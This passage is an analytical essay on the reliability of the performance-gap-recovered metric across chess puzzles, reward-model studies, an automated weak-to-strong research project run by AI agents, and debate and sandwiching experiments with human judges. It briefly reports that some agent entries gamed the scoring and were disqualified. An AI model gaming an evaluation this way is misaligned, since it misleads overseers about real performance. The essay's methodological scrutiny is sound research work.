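The chess experiment measures PGR with much cleaner labels. The model has to name the first move of a puzzle from Lichess, a free chess site, and the reference label is the best move.

According to Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!*, the site built its current puzzle system from games played there, using the chess engine Stockfish 12. The engine searched 40 million positions for each puzzle position, and the designers aimed for puzzles with a single, completely clear solution. According to the dataset's description, Lichess went through 300 million analysed games and re-analysed the interesting positions with Stockfish versions 12 to 15, which took more than 50 years of processor time.

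An engine can still be wrong, and a second move may occasionally be just as good. But the engine doesn't share the habits of human annotators. The models learned chess from games between people rated 1800 or higher, so a model that only imitates people loses credit in positions where they tend to miss the best move. A model's wrong answer will also seldom match a wrong label, because there are many possible moves.

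Even with these labels, PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors, so label errors are not needed to explain a low PGR. When supervisor and student were close in size, though, PGR could exceed 40% on chess but stayed under 20% on reward modelling. Noisy preferences, if they affect PGR at all, probably do so in these comparisons. But these comparisons also have the smallest performance gaps, which make PGR least reliable.

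### Reward models with almost no gap

A more recent study of reward models, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), shows how severe this problem can be. The researchers trained weak and strong models on one preference dataset, then tested them both on that dataset and on others collected from different annotators. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The two model pairs were Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B, and Llama models with about one and eight billion parameters.

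The paper averages accuracies over three seeds before dividing to calculate PGR, which is the right order. Two of the resulting PGRs are 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%. The first, which the paper describes as high, is for a student trained with the confidence method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset.

The score of 1,537.5% is a sign that the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was close to zero. For example, a gain of 1.23 points over a gap of 0.08 points gives exactly that score, though the paper's actual numbers may differ. On another harmlessness dataset, the best gain for the Qwen models was 1.48 points. A gain of that size here would imply a gap of about 0.1 points, or two answers in a test of 2,000. Correcting one wrong label that favoured the ceiling over the supervisor would reduce that gap to zero.

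Le and colleagues also report differences in accuracy, including the student's gain on its own dataset and its gain on a different one, and they base their main findings on these differences. One method left a student 15.67 points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3, and no plausible amount of label error or bad luck would turn that into a success. Gains of around a point on the harmlessness data are much less certain.

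Random label errors multiply a gain by 1 − 2e, and e can vary between datasets, which makes gains harder to compare across datasets. PGR avoids this problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists noise rates of 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% for the original HelpSteer and 38.97% for HH-RLHF. Two of the six datasets that Le and colleagues used are part of HH-RLHF. If these were rates of random error, a true gain of 5 points would be measured as 4.9 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, 4.6 on HelpSteer and only 1.1 on HH-RLHF. A student could then seem to transfer badly to HH-RLHF just because the dataset's test labels are poor.

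Those rates shouldn't be taken too literally. The same list gives 47.77% for a fourth dataset, close to what random labelling would produce, and rates this far apart may not measure the same kind of noise. Whatever the true rates, shrinkage can't turn a gain into a loss. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with Le and colleagues' own method scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. If that isn't chance, either the training failed to transfer or the label errors favour the supervisor.

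### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached it in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which reached 0.23.

The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers chose this pair partly because the gap between them was substantial. That was sensible, since a larger gap makes the ratio more precise, but the result doesn't cover pairs that are close in ability. One test set came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and a second came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks for reward models.

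The write-up gives PGRs, but neither it nor Anthropic's summary includes the three accuracies behind them. Others could measure W and C, since the code and data are public and each training run takes less than two hours. Until then, readers can only ask how wide the gap between W and C must be for the result to hold.

This matters because the agents could submit answers without limit, so some of the 0.97 may be luck. As an illustration, suppose the agents had tried 1,000 equally good students whose test scores each had an independent standard error of 1 point:

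| Gap | Accuracy difference between PGRs of 0.97 and 0.23 | PGR added by taking the best of 1,000 | 0.97 without the luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3.7 points | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 10 points | 7.4 points | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 20 points | 14.8 points | 0.16 | 0.81 |

Real runs would share part of their error, which reduces the effect of luck, and some of the students really were better than others. This objection therefore doesn't remove the agents' advantage over the human baseline if the gap is 10 points or more. Most of the advantage could disappear if the gap is 5 points, but that is unlikely because the researchers called the gap "substantial".

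Repeated scoring also favours student models that match systematic errors in the test labels. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the scoring.

Separate PGRs for the two chat tests would help here. A student that had learned the HelpSteer annotators' habits should do better on the HelpSteer test than on the other one, whose labels come from a different source. A high PGR on both would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the researchers found that on mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in a dataset could also do well on the test meant to differ from it.

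The ceiling is also worth checking. Wen and colleagues describe a method with a PGR of 0.93 that trains 16 copies of the student with different seeds and combines their predictions. Combining models usually improves accuracy, even when all the models learned from the same labels. If the ceiling was a single model, part of the 0.93 comes from having 16 students instead of one. A fair ceiling would combine 16 models trained on reference labels.

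#### What happened on other tasks

The best evidence that the methods work comes from tasks the agents hadn't optimised for. The researchers applied two of the methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code. They allowed themselves to tune settings but not to change the methods.

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
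| A second method | Lower than 0.97 | 0.75 | Negative |
| Best human-tuned baseline | 0.23 | Not stated in the text | About half of 0.47 |

A lucky seed on the chat test can't produce a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics. The habits of chat annotators can't either, because their preferences don't affect whether a mathematical answer is correct. Tuning the settings may have raised the score, but it allows far less selection than 800 hours of searching. The coding result suggests that the method is also useful for coding, though it recovered less than half of the gap.

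The trial on Anthropic's own training system was less successful. On a chat helpfulness dataset with Claude Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used a different one, which estimates how often the weak labels are wrong and had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task. So the method that scored 0.97 may never have had a production trial.

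Half a point is also hard to interpret without a gap to compare it with, since it would be a quarter of a 2-point gap but only a fortieth of a 20-point gap. The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, because they prompted it only for a one-letter choice between two replies, which gave too weak a signal to correct many labels. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the method works in production and only weak evidence that it can't.

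The results still support the conclusions that the agents found better methods than the human-tuned baselines for this pair of models, and that at least one of these methods works on more than one kind of task. Confirming the claim of closing 97% of the gap on chat preferences requires a fresh test set, independently checked labels and the three accuracies. The later study by Chen and colleagues partly addresses the problem by requiring agents to improve several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one.

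### Debate with human judges

In studies with human judges, the gaps are often wide and the ceiling is the main difficulty. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had language models debate questions from QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. Only the debaters could see the passage. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. Language-model judges went from 48% to 76%.

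W and S are therefore 60% and 88% for people, but C is open to choice. In *QuALITY* (2022), the paper that introduced the test, people who read the passages scored 93.5%. The ratios in this table are calculated from these rounded accuracies:

| Ceiling | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 95%, correct if 5% of the key is randomly wrong | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 93.5%, people who read the passage | 0.84 | 0.62 |

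Debate added 28 points for both kinds of judge. The ratio is higher for humans only because they started closer to the ceiling, so it doesn't show that they made better use of the debates.

The 93.5% figure is probably too low for this experiment. The original test has four possible answers per question and the debates had two, which should make the task easier for someone who has read the passage. The human ratio is therefore likely to be between 0.70 and 0.84. Errors in the answer key can't move it far outside that range unless they are common. If the errors are random, a 2% error rate would give a ratio of 0.74, and a 12% rate would mean that the judges had already reached the ceiling.

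With so wide a gap, the number of judgments needed is modest. If the judgments are independent and the ceiling is fixed at 100%, the 95% interval around 0.70 is:

- ±0.17 with 100 judgments in each condition
- ±0.09 with 400
- ±0.06 with 1,000

Judgments from one person aren't independent, though, because some people are better judges than others. Suppose 25 people make 40 judgments each, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. Their 1,000 judgments are then equivalent to about 340 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±0.09. Recruiting more judges would narrow the interval more than asking the same people more questions.

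That problem is much worse in the sandwiching study by Bowman and colleagues. On the MMLU questions, they excluded a participant for scoring 84% working alone, and putting that person back raises W from 57% to about 62%. With all five participants included, W would have a standard error of 5.4 points and a 95% interval of about ±15 points, even if the other four had identical scores.

Errors in the MMLU key matter less than this. With a ceiling of 100% and a W of 57%, the gap is 43 points. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of the questions are faulty. If an expert lost credit on all of them, the gap would shrink to 36.5 points and the ratio would rise by 18%. The true correction is probably smaller, since an expert can often match the key on a badly written question. It could be much larger for a sample with many virology questions, which are faulty far more often.

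Bowman and colleagues' largest gain over unaided performance was 36 points. Label errors are unlikely to explain a gain that large, so it is good evidence that assistance helped those participants. A precise performance-gap-recovered score would reflect the choice of participants and ceiling more than the method.

A PGR can't be calculated from the results of some debate studies. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports that judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Using the consultancy score as W and 100% as C gives 10 / 26, or 0.38, but this isn't a PGR because W should be the accuracy of an unaided judge. Debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy doesn't depend on this ratio.

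The weak score is easier to trust in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, because W and S come from the same people and differences in their ability partly cancel in the gain from W to S. The paper's title seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues' accuracies, which show model judges gaining as much from debate as people did. Comparing the two studies by PGR would require the same kind of ceiling in both, and comparing gains in points would require answer keys with similar error rates.
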